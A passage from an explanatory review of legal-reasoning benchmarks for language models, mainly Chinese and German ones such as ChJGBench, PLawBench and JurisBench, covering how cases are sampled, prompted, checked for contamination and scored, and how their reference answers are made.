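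Regional gaps matter because some rules vary by province. For example, each province sets the value at which theft becomes a crime, within a national range of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan. A sample with few cases from the west will rarely test the thresholds that apply there.

Missing cases can also distort scores without changing the mix of topics. In an invented example, citizens bring 1,000 claims against government agencies and win 200. Courts publish 60% of the defeats (480 judgments) and 20% of the wins (40), so citizens win only 7.7% of the published cases. A model that always predicts defeat would be right on 92% of the published cases but only 80% of all cases. Real gaps may not follow this pattern, but outsiders can't rule it out, because they can use case numbers to count the missing judgments but not to learn who won.

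### How ChJGBench draws its sample

Even a complete archive would need careful sampling, because a few kinds of case dominate the courts' work. A random draw would yield many loan disputes and drink-driving cases but hardly any rare ones. Hu, Kong and colleagues first sorted their judgments by type (civil, criminal or administrative) and by year, from 2019 to 2024. Each combination, such as the criminal judgments of 2022, forms a stratum. Sorting by year keeps years with many uploads from taking up too much of the sample.

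Within a stratum, they changed the odds of drawing each category. A category is a charge in criminal cases, a cause of action in civil cases and a type of dispute in administrative ones. Let P be a category's share of the stratum. The first step raises every share to the power τ and divides by the sum of the results, so that the new shares add up to 1:

P̃ = P^τ / (sum of P^τ over all categories).

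With τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches 0 all the categories become equally likely. The second step mixes the new shares with the original ones:

Q = λP + (1 − λ)P̃.

ChJGBench uses τ = 0.5, which means taking square roots, and λ = 0.3, which gives the original odds a weight of 30% and the adjusted odds a weight of 70% in the final odds.

| Charge | P | Square root of P | P̃ | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
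| Dangerous driving | 81% | 0.9 | 56.25% | 63.7% |
| Theft | 9% | 0.3 | 18.75% | 15.8% |
| Fraud | 9% | 0.3 | 18.75% | 15.8% |
| Bigamy | 1% | 0.1 | 6.25% | 4.7% |

The square roots add up to 1.6, so bigamy's adjusted share is 0.1 / 1.6 = 6.25%. Its final share is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 6.25%, or about 4.7%, so a sample of 200 cases would include about nine bigamy cases instead of two. The mixing step has a small effect here, since an exponent of 0.6 with no mixing would give nearly the same shares (62%, 17%, 17% and 4.5%). But mixing guarantees that every category keeps at least 30% of its original share.

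A model that handles 90% of the dangerous-driving cases correctly and 50% of the others would average 82.4% on the original mix of cases and 75.5% on the adjusted one. The adjusted average is fairer to rare cases, but the original better predicts performance on a court's ordinary work. If P and Q are known, the original average can be recovered by weighting each case by P/Q.

The formula can't include a category that courts don't publish, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also takes P from the judgments that the team collected, which may differ from the courts' real caseload. The balance between the three types of case is a separate choice. The 790 administrative judgments make up 23% of ChJGBench, but administrative cases were only about 3% of the civil, criminal and administrative cases that courts concluded in 2025. This difference doesn't matter if readers look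 at the scores for each type separately, which is how Hu, Kong and colleagues report them.

The year of a case also determines which law applies. A court that decided the scooter case in 2019 would have cited Article 6 of the old Tort Liability Law. A model that cites Article 1165 of the Civil Code for that case gives the right rule but cites the wrong statute. Stratifying by year ensures that the benchmark contains such cases, so a model has to account for dates.

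Hu, Kong and colleagues then kept only formal judgments and removed duplicates, incomplete documents and any text that their program couldn't split cleanly into parts. Both the findings of fact and the reasons had to be longer than 100 Chinese characters. That minimum is low, since the reasons average 596 characters, but limiting the set to formal judgments has a larger effect. When a Chinese court dismisses a lawsuit on procedural grounds, it issues a ruling instead of a judgment, so the benchmark doesn't cover whether a court should hear a case.

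Taiwan's judgments need similar filters. Chen and colleagues kept only criminal judgments with separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasons. This removed many summary judgments, which often merge the facts and reasons. The remaining judgments covered more than 700 offence categories, but the team's test excludes categories with fewer than ten cases. ChJGBench, by contrast, keeps rare categories and boosts them modestly.

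### Exams, client files and new cases

Teachers choose exam cases to cover a syllabus, so a small set can span a wide range of law. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) uses 81 public-law cases from a University of Passau course that prepares students for the German state examination. The course authors list the topics covered by each case except one. The lists contain 520 topics, 83% of which appear in only one case. All 81 cases have a detailed model solution, which makes teaching material suitable for testing full legal opinions.

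Exam cases are tidy, which is also their main weakness. Their facts are settled and mostly relevant to the answer, so a student who sees a date knows to check a deadline. A real client may forget to mention an important date, or bring up several that are irrelevant.

Consultation files come closer to that situation. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines edited judgments from China Judgments Online with records of individual consultations and complex cases from leading Chinese law firms. In such material, a client may claim to have been "defrauded" when the facts don't meet the legal elements of fraud. The team also deliberately added difficulties, including emotional language and missing facts, so not all of the confusion comes from the original records.

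This realism takes a lot of expert time. Shi and colleagues recruited 39 legal experts to write the questions and reference answers, and each item took about three hours. The 850 items therefore took roughly 2,550 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The selection is also narrow, because law firms see people who can find and usually pay a lawyer, and the firms put forward their complex cases.

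Lawyers can also invent cases. For BenGER, Nagl and colleagues wrote 15 exam-style cases and 531 short questions, and added 581 existing cases from the *Zeitschrift für das Juristische Studium* (ZJS), a German journal for law students. The new cases were unpublished when the models answered them. Because there were only 15, however, the scores on them are imprecise. The margin of error for Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 8.3 points out of 100 on the new cases and 1.0 on the journal cases.

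### Personal data and copyright

Chinese copyright law doesn't protect court judgments, but using them can raise privacy problems because they describe real people. Teaching cases usually avoid this problem because the people in them are invented, but their text is under copyright.

Chinese courts already replace many parties' names before they publish a judgment, typically with a surname and a character meaning "a certain". Some courts also hid judges' names until they were ordered to stop in January 2026 (Caixin Global, *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings*, 2026). Removing the parties' names doesn't make them anonymous. If a benchmark item quotes an unusual sentence from a judgment, anyone can search for it, find the original and read the details that the benchmark's builders removed. Local news reports may give the person's name.

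Hu, Kong and colleagues mask identifying details and anything else that would let a reader search for the source, then review the data again before release. But heavy masking can remove facts needed to answer the legal question. Without the date of an accident, nobody can tell whether the Civil Code or the old Tort Liability Law applies, and without the value of a stolen phone, the sentencing range may be unclear. A safer method is to change such details consistently within the limits the law sets, for example by moving an accident from March to May of the same year. Someone with legal training then has to check that the answer stays the same.

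Copyright helps explain why builders release some exam cases and withhold others. Taiwan's copyright law excludes the questions of official examinations, so Chen and colleagues could use them freely. Nagl and colleagues got permission to republish the vast majority of the German journal cases in their dataset, and they link to free online copies of the others. The Passau cases are harder to release because most are based on original state-exam papers under copyright and the university still uses them for teaching. Zubaer and colleagues have published their scores, their code and the material for their statute-search task, but not the cases, the model solutions or the essays that the models wrote.

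### Contamination and how to test for it

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may repeat an answer it has read instead of working one out, which makes its score too high. Judgments and journal articles are at particular risk because they are on the open web. Hu, Kong and colleagues write that they can't fully determine whether their cases, similar cases or texts derived from them were in the training data, especially for models whose makers keep that data secret. They removed duplicates within their own collection, but this doesn't address copies elsewhere.

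One way to look for contamination is to search a model's answers for copied text. Zubaer and colleagues tested 32 models on the 81 Passau cases. For each answer, they found the longest run of words that matched the sample solution to that case exactly.

Suppose the model solution to the scooter case contains the sentence "R broke the mirror of O's scooter and thereby injured O's property." An essay with the words "R lost control and broke the mirror of O's scooter" shares six consecutive words with it. That alone proves little, because two lawyers writing about the same accident will use some of the same phrases, and German legal opinions rely on standard wording and quote the same statutes.

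The team therefore also compared each essay with the solutions to four other cases. These controls share the legal style and much of the statutory language, but none of the facts. The median longest run of shared words was 7 for an essay's own case and 5 for the controls. If a model had memorised a solution, the team would expect runs dozens or hundreds of words above the control level. Only five essays had a run of 20 words or more, and the longest was 38. In all five, the shared text was a quotation from the exam question, a statute or a court decision that both texts cited. For every model, the median gap between an essay's own case and the controls was only one to three words.

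This is good evidence that the models didn't recite the Passau solutions. The test can't detect a model that paraphrases a solution it has read. "By smashing a mirror that belonged to O, R violated O's ownership" makes the same point as the sentence from the model solution, but the longest run of words they share is a single word. The test also can't show whether a model had seen the case facts without the solution, as Zubaer and colleagues acknowledge. Such a model might know from an online discussion which issues the examiners wanted, which would improve its essay without leaving any copied text. Most of the cases come from real exams, so versions of them may well exist in other courses' materials.

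A researcher can also test whether a model saw a case in training by giving it the first half and asking it to continue word for word, but this works only if the model has memorised the text closely. Researchers can also compare the model's scores on cases from before and after its training data ends. ChJGBench's division by year would allow this, but a difference in scores could also come from changes in the law or in what courts publish.

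One part of BenGER uses public cases and the other uses unpublished ones, and the models ranked similarly on both. Nagl and colleagues warn against concluding from this that contamination had little effect, since contamination that raised every model's score in proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. They did not test directly for memorised text.

### Private and public test sets

Secrecy is the simplest protection against future contamination. If nobody posts the Passau solutions online, the next generation of models is unlikely to learn them. Secrecy also prevents developers from training a model on the test, which Nagl and colleagues name as a risk for BenGER.

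The protection is incomplete because testing a model means showing it the questions. Zubaer and colleagues ran 17 of their 32 models through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to companies that host models. The case facts therefore left the university, although the tested models never received the model solutions. The overlap test can't detect exposure to the facts alone.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, and even a small error can change a benchmark's results a lot, as the accent error in the Czech task shows. Without the university's help, outsiders can't check whether a Passau solution is out of date, grade the essays again or run a new model. BenGER is much easier to check because anyone can recompute its results.

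Keeping the test set private achieves less for judgments, since the originals are already on a public website, and using new cases protects better. Hu, Kong and colleagues suggest rerunning their sampling procedure regularly, and the roughly 11 million uploads a year would supply enough new judgments. Each new edition would be safe only from models whose training data ends before its judgments went online. Scores from different editions would not be directly comparable unless the team reran some of the older models.

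For exam-style cases, it is probably best to have a large public set for checking the method and a smaller private set for testing new models. The private cases should match the public ones in subject and difficulty. Otherwise, a gap between the two scores could come from those differences rather than from models having seen the public cases in training. Outside lawyers could inspect the private cases under a confidentiality agreement, and the builders could publish each batch once they had replaced it. This costs more than either BenGER or GPBam on its own, since someone has to keep writing new cases.

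## How the task and its prompt are written

To turn a case into a prompt, benchmark builders decide who narrates the facts, what to leave out, whether to name the legal question, what form the answer should take, and whether the model answers once or works through several steps. Because of these choices, two benchmarks that start from the same judgment can test different skills.

### Facts that give away the result

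The easiest prompt copies the court's findings of fact, which the judge wrote knowing the result. In the scooter case, they might read:

> Chen was looking at his phone instead of the road and struck Zhao's scooter, which was lawfully parked in a marked bay. The traffic police found Chen fully responsible. Zhao spent 200 yuan on a new mirror.

A model that knows no law can still work out from this that Chen must pay. "Failed to watch the road" establishes fault, "lawfully" rules out reducing the damages for Zhao's own carelessness, and the police finding assigns blame.

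An editor can remove the legal wording, for example by changing "failed to watch the road" to "was reading a message". The judge's selection is harder to undo. If the findings mention the parking bay and leave out the weather, the model can infer that the bay matters. The editor also has to recover the rejected version of events from the parties' arguments. A more neutral prompt might read:

> Chen was reading a message while cycling. His bicycle hit Zhao's scooter and broke the mirror. Zhao says the scooter stood inside the bay. Chen says its front wheel stuck out into the cycle lane. A photo taken ten minutes later shows the wheel on the line.

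Now the model has to weigh evidence and consider whether both sides were careless.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JurisBench* from Chinese civil judgments and had students copy passages word for word into the test data. One task supplies the facts that the court found proved and asks which of them support the court's decision. All ten models scored between 0.87 and 0.93 out of 1 on a similarity measure, which suggests that finding the answer in the supplied text is easy. The measure is also lenient. When the team instead counted the key terms that an answer should contain, the models recovered only 42% to 64% of them.

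A prompt based on a judgment still relies on the court's findings, even when it retells them in another voice. *LexPilot* (2026), a consultation test, turns the header and facts of a judgment into a layperson's request for advice. The user sounds like a client but knows what the court established after examining both sides' evidence. *LexIssue* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the disputed issues, uses forms in which each party states its case. Original pleadings are hard to obtain in large numbers, so *LexIssue* synthesises these forms from judgments. Each side has its own voice, but the content still comes from the judge's summary.

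JurisBench limits the leak by releasing information in the order it emerges in a lawsuit. The model first sees the plaintiff's argument, then the defendant's, and only later the court's facts.

### Clients who leave things out

PLawBench, which Shi and colleagues built from edited judgments and law-firm files, gives the model less reliable facts. It has 60 consultation questions, 750 case analyses and 40 drafting tasks. In the consultation and drafting tasks, a client tells the story, often with strong feelings, wrong legal terms and irrelevant detail.

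Shi and colleagues print two versions of one case. In the first, a woman named Qiao says that a childhood friend, Lin Tao, got her a job as assistant to a trading company's general manager, for 16,000 yuan a month. She worked long hours, and foreign customers sent her thank-you emails. The social insurance records name the company as her employer, but it never paid her, even during maternity leave.

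The second version is written like a bar exam question and includes what Qiao left out. Lin was her boyfriend, the customers belonged to a business he controlled personally, and she had paid the insurance contributions herself. The company never recorded her attendance or gave her a staff badge. These facts make the main question whether she was ever an employee. A model given only her account has to recognize that she may not have been one and ask about it.

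In the consultation task, the model answers only with questions. It is prompted to act as a senior lawyer and ask at least 25 numbered questions, starting with the most important. A grader then checks how many of the withheld facts the questions would bring out. In the scooter case, "Where exactly did you park?" would earn marks, but "How long have you owned the scooter?" probably would not.

The task measures only part of the skill of interviewing a client. The prompt states that clients conceal unfavourable facts, so the model doesn't have to recognise this risk unprompted. Nobody answers the model's questions, so it can't follow up on an evasive reply, and a long list that covers everything is a good strategy. The model's instructions also conflict with the grader's, which describe a list of 10 to 25 questions.

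*DLawBench* (2026) lets the consultation run over several turns. On its Chinese-law questions, GPT-5.5 scored highest for resolving the client's problem, with 0.612, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.468. The gap between them was much smaller on covering the facts (0.898 and 0.824) than on inquiry (0.635 and 0.414).

### Naming the legal question

A question can reveal part of its answer. "Does Article 1173 reduce Chen's liability?" gives the model both the issue and the provision. The model has to find both itself if the question is "Must Chen pay?", and with "What can Zhao do?" it also isn't told which result Zhao wants.

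PLawBench's case analyses often name the result in dispute but not the legal issue. In one, a buyer pays 50,000 yuan for cryptocurrency-mining machines, refuses them because they are the wrong model, and gets no refund. The question is whether the court should order the seller to return the money with interest. According to the reference analysis, the first step is to decide whether the contract is valid, because China restricts this trade. The contract is void, so the repayment rules for void contracts apply, and both sides' fault affects the interest. The language model whose answer Shi and colleagues discuss assumed the contract was valid and treated the case as a breach. If the prompt had asked about validity, the model could not have skipped that step.

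Giving models a list of possible answers helps even more. Chinese courts file civil cases under official categories called causes of action, such as "motor vehicle traffic accident liability dispute". Chen, Li and colleagues asked models to classify 2,820 cases from 282 of these categories, with and without a list of the categories.

| Model | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
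| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 0.1% |

Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the categories but can't recall them. Part of the drop probably occurs because a model can describe the dispute correctly in its own words and still miss the official label.

### What the answer must look like

*Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) tested three models on Taiwanese law questions twice, once asking only for the answer and once also asking for reasons. In civil law, each model's score changed by no more than two percentage points. In criminal law, Llama fell from 68.8% to 46.0% when it had to give reasons, Gemma fell from 68.7% to 64.0%, and GPT-4o mini stayed at 44.5%. The experiment doesn't show why Llama's score fell so much.

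PLawBench's case-analysis prompt requires four headings in a fixed order: conclusion, case facts, reasoning process and statutory basis. Putting the conclusion first, as a German judgment does, can hurt a model that writes its answer straight away, because it commits to a result before working through the law. This is less of a problem for a model that reasons in a separate draft first. The prompt also asks for the original text of every provision the answer cites, but doesn't supply any statutes.

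Worked examples have less predictable effects. Chen, Li and colleagues added one solved case to the prompt for 100 test cases. Most scores barely changed, but Qwen3's score rose by 0.37 for naming the relevant laws and fell by 0.59 for writing the court's reasons. These figures should be read with caution, because adding Llama 3.3's reported gains to its main scores would put it above the maximum of 1 on two tasks. The comparison must therefore have used a different baseline.

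### PLawBench's scores

Shi and colleagues tested 24 models from ten families. The table shows the model with the highest total in each family. All scores are percentages of the available marks.

| Model | Total | Consultation | Case analysis | Facts | Statutes | Plaintiff's document | Defendant's document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.67 | 79.57 | 66.37 | 88.26 | 48.59 | 58.25 | 63.42 |
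| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.47 | 68.92 | 68.00 | 83.61 | 53.61 | 56.54 | 68.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.35 | 70.17 | 64.95 | 77.79 | 46.42 | 63.84 | 68.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.75 | 75.76 | 67.17 | 90.97 | 45.10 | 49.33 | 57.43 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 63.88 | 75.02 | 61.79 | 83.12 | 43.69 | 48.59 | 71.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 63.23 | 72.09 | 64.11 | 86.35 | 44.19 | 46.13 | 65.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 60.49 | 63.19 | 61.37 | 77.05 | 42.26 | 51.65 | 62.77 |
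| Kimi K2 | 57.27 | 62.73 | 60.26 | 80.96 | 40.27 | 41.78 | 55.54 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52.67 | 59.07 | 58.17 | 89.94 | 21.55 | 30.25 | 48.22 |
| Ernie 5.0 | 51.39 | 27.79 | 62.89 | 85.84 | 40.96 | 46.70 | 49.18 |

The case-analysis score includes "Facts" and "Statutes". The other 14 models' totals ranged from 35.76 (GPT-4o) to 67.76 (GPT-5). Newer models have since replaced the leaders.

All 24 models scored much lower on statutes than on facts. Facts are easier because the prompt contains them and the model only has to pick out the relevant ones, while it has to recall the provisions from memory. One of the smallest models, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, scored 89.98 on facts, higher than GPT-5.2, but only 23.76 on statutes.

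Twenty-three models also wrote weaker documents for plaintiffs than for defendants. The only exception was a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, which did better for plaintiffs by less than two points. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to "blind compliance", in which a model drafts the document as instructed even if the claim belongs to someone other than the client or the chosen court has no jurisdiction. They found DeepSeek and Kimi especially prone to this.

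Blind compliance probably explains only part of the gap. Claude 4.5 was among the models that made fewer mistakes about who can sue, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had gaps of 15 and 11 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gap of 4 points in its standard version and 19 in its thinking version. The two kinds of document also differ in difficulty, because a plaintiff's lawyer has to choose the court, the defendant and the claims, while a defendant's lawyer responds to those choices.

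The prompt also leaves little room for objections. It includes a warning that the client's account may contain traps, but it requires the document alone, with no comments. If the scooter belongs to Zhao's sister, for example, a lawyer would tell Zhao that his sister should sue, but the model can only name her as the plaintiff instead of him or write the claim he asked for.

### How the total is calculated

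PLawBench's total score weights consultation, case analysis and drafting at 2, 5 and 3. Shi and colleagues say these weights reflect the number of questions in each task, but the tasks have 60, 750 and 40 questions, which would give weights of about 7%, 88% and 5%. Under the published weights, a drafting question counts on average about eleven times as much as a case-analysis question.

The choice of weights changes which model ranks first. If the weights were proportional to the question counts, Claude Opus 4.5 would lead with 67.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 would both have 67.4.

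GPT-5.2's drafting results also contain an error. For the other 23 models, the drafting score is the average of the plaintiff and defendant scores. GPT-5.2's drafting score is 68.58, but its two parts average 60.84, so either the drafting score or at least one of the parts is wrong. If the parts are correct, GPT-5.2's total falls to 67.35, and GPT-5 comes first with 67.76. Either way, the top models are too close for the table to establish a clear winner.

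The number of models is also inconsistent. Shi and colleagues' January 2026 paper lists scores for 24 models, but its abstract gives the total as ten. The abstract of the July 2026 version, published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, also gives ten models and the same 850 questions.

### Tasks in several steps

In some PLawBench case analyses, including the one on mining machines, reasoning earns marks only if it follows a fixed order. Every model scored lower on these questions, and leading models such as Gemini and GPT-5 lost more than 6 to 8% on reasoning. The drop reflects the stricter marking, but the ordered problems may also be harder.

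JurisBench spreads the steps over separate prompts. It uses 1,000 cases about liability for motor vehicle accidents and follows the work of a Chinese civil judge in four phases:

1. The model reads the plaintiff's argument and names the cause of action.
2. It adds the defendant's argument and identifies the disputed issues.
3. It receives the court's facts, selects the relevant ones, finds the laws and articles, and writes the reasons.
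4. It calculates the compensation, decides the claims and names the court that would hear an appeal.

Few judgments are suitable for such a test. Chen, Li and colleagues started with 64,504 documents and kept 3,204, about 5%, from which they drew the 1,000 cases at random. The most common problem, affecting 86% of the documents, was that they couldn't extract a passage setting out the disputed issues. The benchmark is therefore skewed towards cases in which the judge stated the issues clearly.

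In the assisted version, every phase starts from the correct results of the earlier ones, so a model that names the wrong cause of action in phase 1 still receives the right one in phase 2. This shows which steps are hard. Choosing the exact articles was the hardest for most models, and the best F1 score on the 394 simple cases was 0.535, by Gemini 3 Pro.

The team then multiplied each model's scores on the nine tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest product, 7.9%, followed by Qwen3 with 5.0%. Low scores on a few tasks reduce the product sharply. If Gemini 3 Pro had chosen every article correctly and scored the same on everything else, its product would have been 14.8%. The product is useful for comparing models, but it is not the share of cases that a model handles correctly, because some of the nine scores measure text similarity, and a similarity of 0.92 doesn't mean a 92% chance of success.

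Cases that take judges more work were not consistently harder for models. Qwen3's product rose from 5.0% on simple cases to 8.3% on complex ones, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 7.9% to 4.5%.

In the unassisted version, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 had to continue from their own earlier answers, and a score of zero on any task ended the case. Gemini 3 Pro most often failed first at identifying the disputed issues (50.6% of its first failures), and Qwen3 at selecting the facts (37.4%). Choosing the articles accounted for only 1.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's first failures and 7.2% of Qwen3's, although it was a weak point in the assisted version. This is probably because one correct article among several wrong ones is enough to avoid a zero. Even among the cases that reached the last task, the average product was only 7.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 5.1% for Qwen3.

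### Tools and simulated people

A legal question can also require a model to look things up. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives models 37 tools for searching 17 collections of data on Chinese companies, courts, law firms, statutes and cases. One question asks which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. The model has to look up that court's district first, then list the courts there.

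To write such questions, the team mapped which tools' outputs can be used as inputs to other tools and chose paths of one to five steps. A question generated directly from a path would reveal the solution by listing each step, so GPT-4 reworded the questions to sound natural, and people checked them. The set has 280 of these questions and 20 writing tasks. The score is the share of keywords in the reference answer that also appear in the model's reply.

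GPT-4o scored highest of the eight models, at 79.08%. It scored 92.6% on one-step questions and 61.2% on five-step questions. Five independent steps at 92.6% each would give 68%, so accumulated errors could explain most of the drop.

That result depended on the working method in the prompt. GPT-4o scored 79.08% with ReAct and 47.6% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking, using a tool and reading the result. On the writing tasks, planning ahead scored higher, at 79.7% compared with 65.4% for ReAct. These results are from 2024, and the models are now old.

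*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) introduces J1-EVAL, in which the model interacts with simulated people in six scenarios: answering general legal questions, advising a client, drafting a claim, drafting a defence, and presiding over a civil or a criminal trial. GPT-4o plays the clients, lawyers and prosecutors, using facts from real judgments and articles. Clients and parties also have personality traits, so some may be more talkative or anxious than others. The paper reports 508 simulations in total, but the counts for its three levels add up to 538.

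Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 17 models, scoring 62.3% for results and 50.2% for following the procedure. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on yes-or-no questions of legal knowledge, at 72.5%, but got only 13.9% on procedure because it almost never completed a trial.

In J1-EVAL, 14 of the 17 models did better on the content of statements of claim than on that of defences, which contradicts PLawBench's drafting results. One likely reason is that J1-EVAL's plaintiffs already have the claims that a real plaintiff brought, so the model mostly has to collect and record them, while PLawBench's plaintiffs make unreasonable demands that the model has to correct.

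Simulated people also add uncertainty, since the results depend on how well a model plays them. GPT-4o rated the consistency of the simulated roles at 90 to 95 out of 100, whereas human raters gave 74 to 76. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test for five models with Qwen3-32B playing the other roles, the scores changed but the ranking stayed the same. Researchers still use J1-EVAL. For example, *Test-Time Agent Evolution for Long-Horizon Legal Reasoning* (2026) ran it with small models such as Qwen3.5-4B.

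J1-EVAL's scenarios are separate, so a mistake in drafting the claim never affects the trial. In *LegalWorld*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier simulators for restarting each scenario from the same correct facts. Their simulation links five stages of Chinese civil litigation, so what a model does in one stage carries over to the next. No model led in all three of consultation, drafting and courtroom advocacy.

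## How reference answers are made and checked

A benchmark score measures how often a model's answers match the reference answers, so a model loses marks for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong. To get reference answers, benchmark builders copy official exam keys, adopt court decisions, pay lawyers to write solutions, or have a language model draft answers for lawyers to review.

### Official exam keys

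Exam authorities have good reason to get their answer keys right, because candidates who fail by one point will look hard for a mistake. The examiners who set a question also know which provision they had in mind.

Some answer keys still contain mistakes. There appears to be no published audit of the key to a lawyers' licensing exam in a civil-law country, so the nearest evidence comes from another subject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked the original exam papers whenever at most one model had chosen the official answer. It found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, and none in the keys to two other exams with 48 in total. The other questions it checked were difficult, or relied on a picture or an earlier question that the models didn't have.

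An answer key can also become wrong when the law changes. Cao and colleagues warn that the labels in their Japanese bar-exam dataset don't reflect later changes. For example, 19-year-olds in Japan could generally cancel contracts made without a parent's consent until April 2022, when the age of majority fell from 20 to 18. A model that applied current law to a true/false item on this point from an older exam would now be marked wrong.

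An answer key must list one option as correct even where lawyers disagree. For example, scholars disagree about how many elements tort liability has in China, so some of them would be marked wrong whichever number the key gave.

### Court decisions

A court's decision has an authority that other reference answers lack, because the judge heard both sides and the result binds the parties. But the decision may not be final. In China, a party can usually appeal once, and the higher court can change the result or send the case back.

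Few cases are appealed. A Xinhua report by Feng (2026), *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, puts the appeal rate for first-instance civil and commercial cases at 2.88% in 2025. Most of these cases were economic disputes such as sales and loans. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Supreme People's Court statistics showing that 10% to 11% of second-instance cases ended in a reversal between 2021 and 2023. The two figures cover different years and different mixes of cases, but together they suggest that about 29 of every 1,000 first-instance cases are appealed and about three end with a different result.

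The rate in a benchmark is probably higher, because the 1,000 cases include court-mediated settlements, which parties can't appeal, while a benchmark contains only judgments and is often weighted towards disputed ones. A judgment that nobody appealed also isn't necessarily right. With 200 yuan at stake, neither Chen nor Zhao would be likely to spend time on an appeal. China Judgments Online doesn't link a first-instance judgment to the appeal, so builders who want to exclude reversed judgments have to match the documents themselves.

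Judicial discretion causes a different problem, since two judges can decide differently without either being wrong. Suppose the front wheel of Zhao's scooter did stick out into the cycle lane. Article 1173 allows the court to reduce Chen's liability but sets no percentage. One judge might order Chen to pay 160 yuan and another 140. A benchmark that used either judgment as its only reference would mark the other wrong. A fairer benchmark would accept a range, or check only whether the answer mentions Zhao's share of the fault.

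Builders also introduce errors when they turn judgments into data. *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of whether models can find mistakes in judgments, reuses an older collection of Chinese court documents. Some of the collection's charge labels were wrong, especially where a defendant faced several charges, because they mixed earlier charges with those on trial. The builders extracted the labels again with fixed text patterns. For *DLawBench*, 25 legal annotators checked every field that a model had extracted from 461 Chinese and American cases against the original court opinions.

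Other teams check only a sample. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes a Korean dataset whose builders corrected the test items by hand but left the training items as a model had labelled them. They then inspected 50 training items. One (2%) was unanswerable because the source lacked some information, and the model's labelling errors were minor. With a sample this small, the true rate of unanswerable items could be from almost zero to about 11%.

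### Solutions that lawyers write

A lawyer who writes a solution for a benchmark can set out every step, which an answer key or a court's order doesn't do. The lawyer can also fit the solution to the exact facts in the prompt. But the benchmark may then treat one person's reading of the case as the only correct one.

PLawBench has the most fully described procedure for such solutions. The 39 annotators were practising lawyers and doctoral candidates, and all had passed China's national legal qualification exam. Shi and colleagues picked out 17 whose work best matched the research team's requirements and put them in charge of validation. Each item went through three steps:

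1. One annotator wrote the facts and the reference answer, with a justification for each step.
2. A second expert reviewed the draft blind and looked for logical inconsistencies.
3. Senior experts settled whatever the two could not.

On average, an item took three hours and cost more than 100 yuan in labour. When the set was complete, professors from Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University audited a random 20% of the cases.

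The team did not use redundant labelling, in which several people answer the same question independently and the builders compare the results. Shi and colleagues explain that legal reasoning seldom has a single correct answer, so they prioritised sound analysis. The premise is right, but it is also a reason to use redundant labelling. A reviewer who reads a finished solution can find gaps in it, but is less likely to think of a different solution that would work equally well. Two lawyers who each start from the facts alone may arrive at both solutions. The team chose the senior group for its agreement with the researchers, which probably made the answers more consistent but may also have removed some useful dissent.

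A second independent solution for a random tenth of the items would have taken only about 255 hours and would have shown how often qualified lawyers disagree on these cases. Writing one for every item could have doubled the work, which is the better argument against doing so.

Nagl (2026) explains in the review *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that German exam law forbids examiners to mark a defensible solution wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. The solution may still earn fewer points if the argument is weak. Benchmarks don't have to follow this rule, and one with a single model solution easily breaks it. In the BenGER study of German case solutions, the LLM judge disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the model solution.

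One of PLawBench's examples shows how this can happen. Lin Yue has made images with an AI tool and accuses a furniture seller of copying them. The first step in the reference answer is to decide whether copyright protects the images, and the second is to decide whether the defendants copied them. According to the reference, the defendants had their own drafts and the designs differ clearly. An answer earns reasoning points only if it takes the two steps in that order. A lawyer could reasonably reach the same result by arguing that, even if copyright protects the images, nobody copied them, but that answer would lose most of the reasoning points.

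### The six stages of CrossLex

When a model writes the questions and answers, lawyers only have to check them, which makes a large benchmark affordable. But reviewers may accept a fluent draft too readily. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) builds several safeguards into this process. Its questions are about how Chinese, Californian and German law apply to the same facts. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification under Chinese law. Under Californian law the minor may be able to cancel it, and under German law it may need the consent of the minor's legal representative, before or after the purchase.

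In the first stage, the team chose 55 legal issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labour law that arise in all three places. For each issue, they recorded the rule in each place, the expected result and the supporting authorities. They also listed facts that could vary, typical errors to use as wrong options, and words that would reveal the country.

The second stage varies those details to turn each of the 55 issues into seven groups of facts, 385 in total. Most groups keep the issue's usual result, while some are designed to produce different results in the three places.

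In the third stage, Qwen-3.6-Plus wrote questions for three tasks from each fact group. In the single task, the tested model gives the result in one named jurisdiction. In the combination task, each option states a result for all three jurisdictions, and the model picks the option whose results are all correct. In the matching task, the model assigns each jurisdiction a conclusion from a pool.

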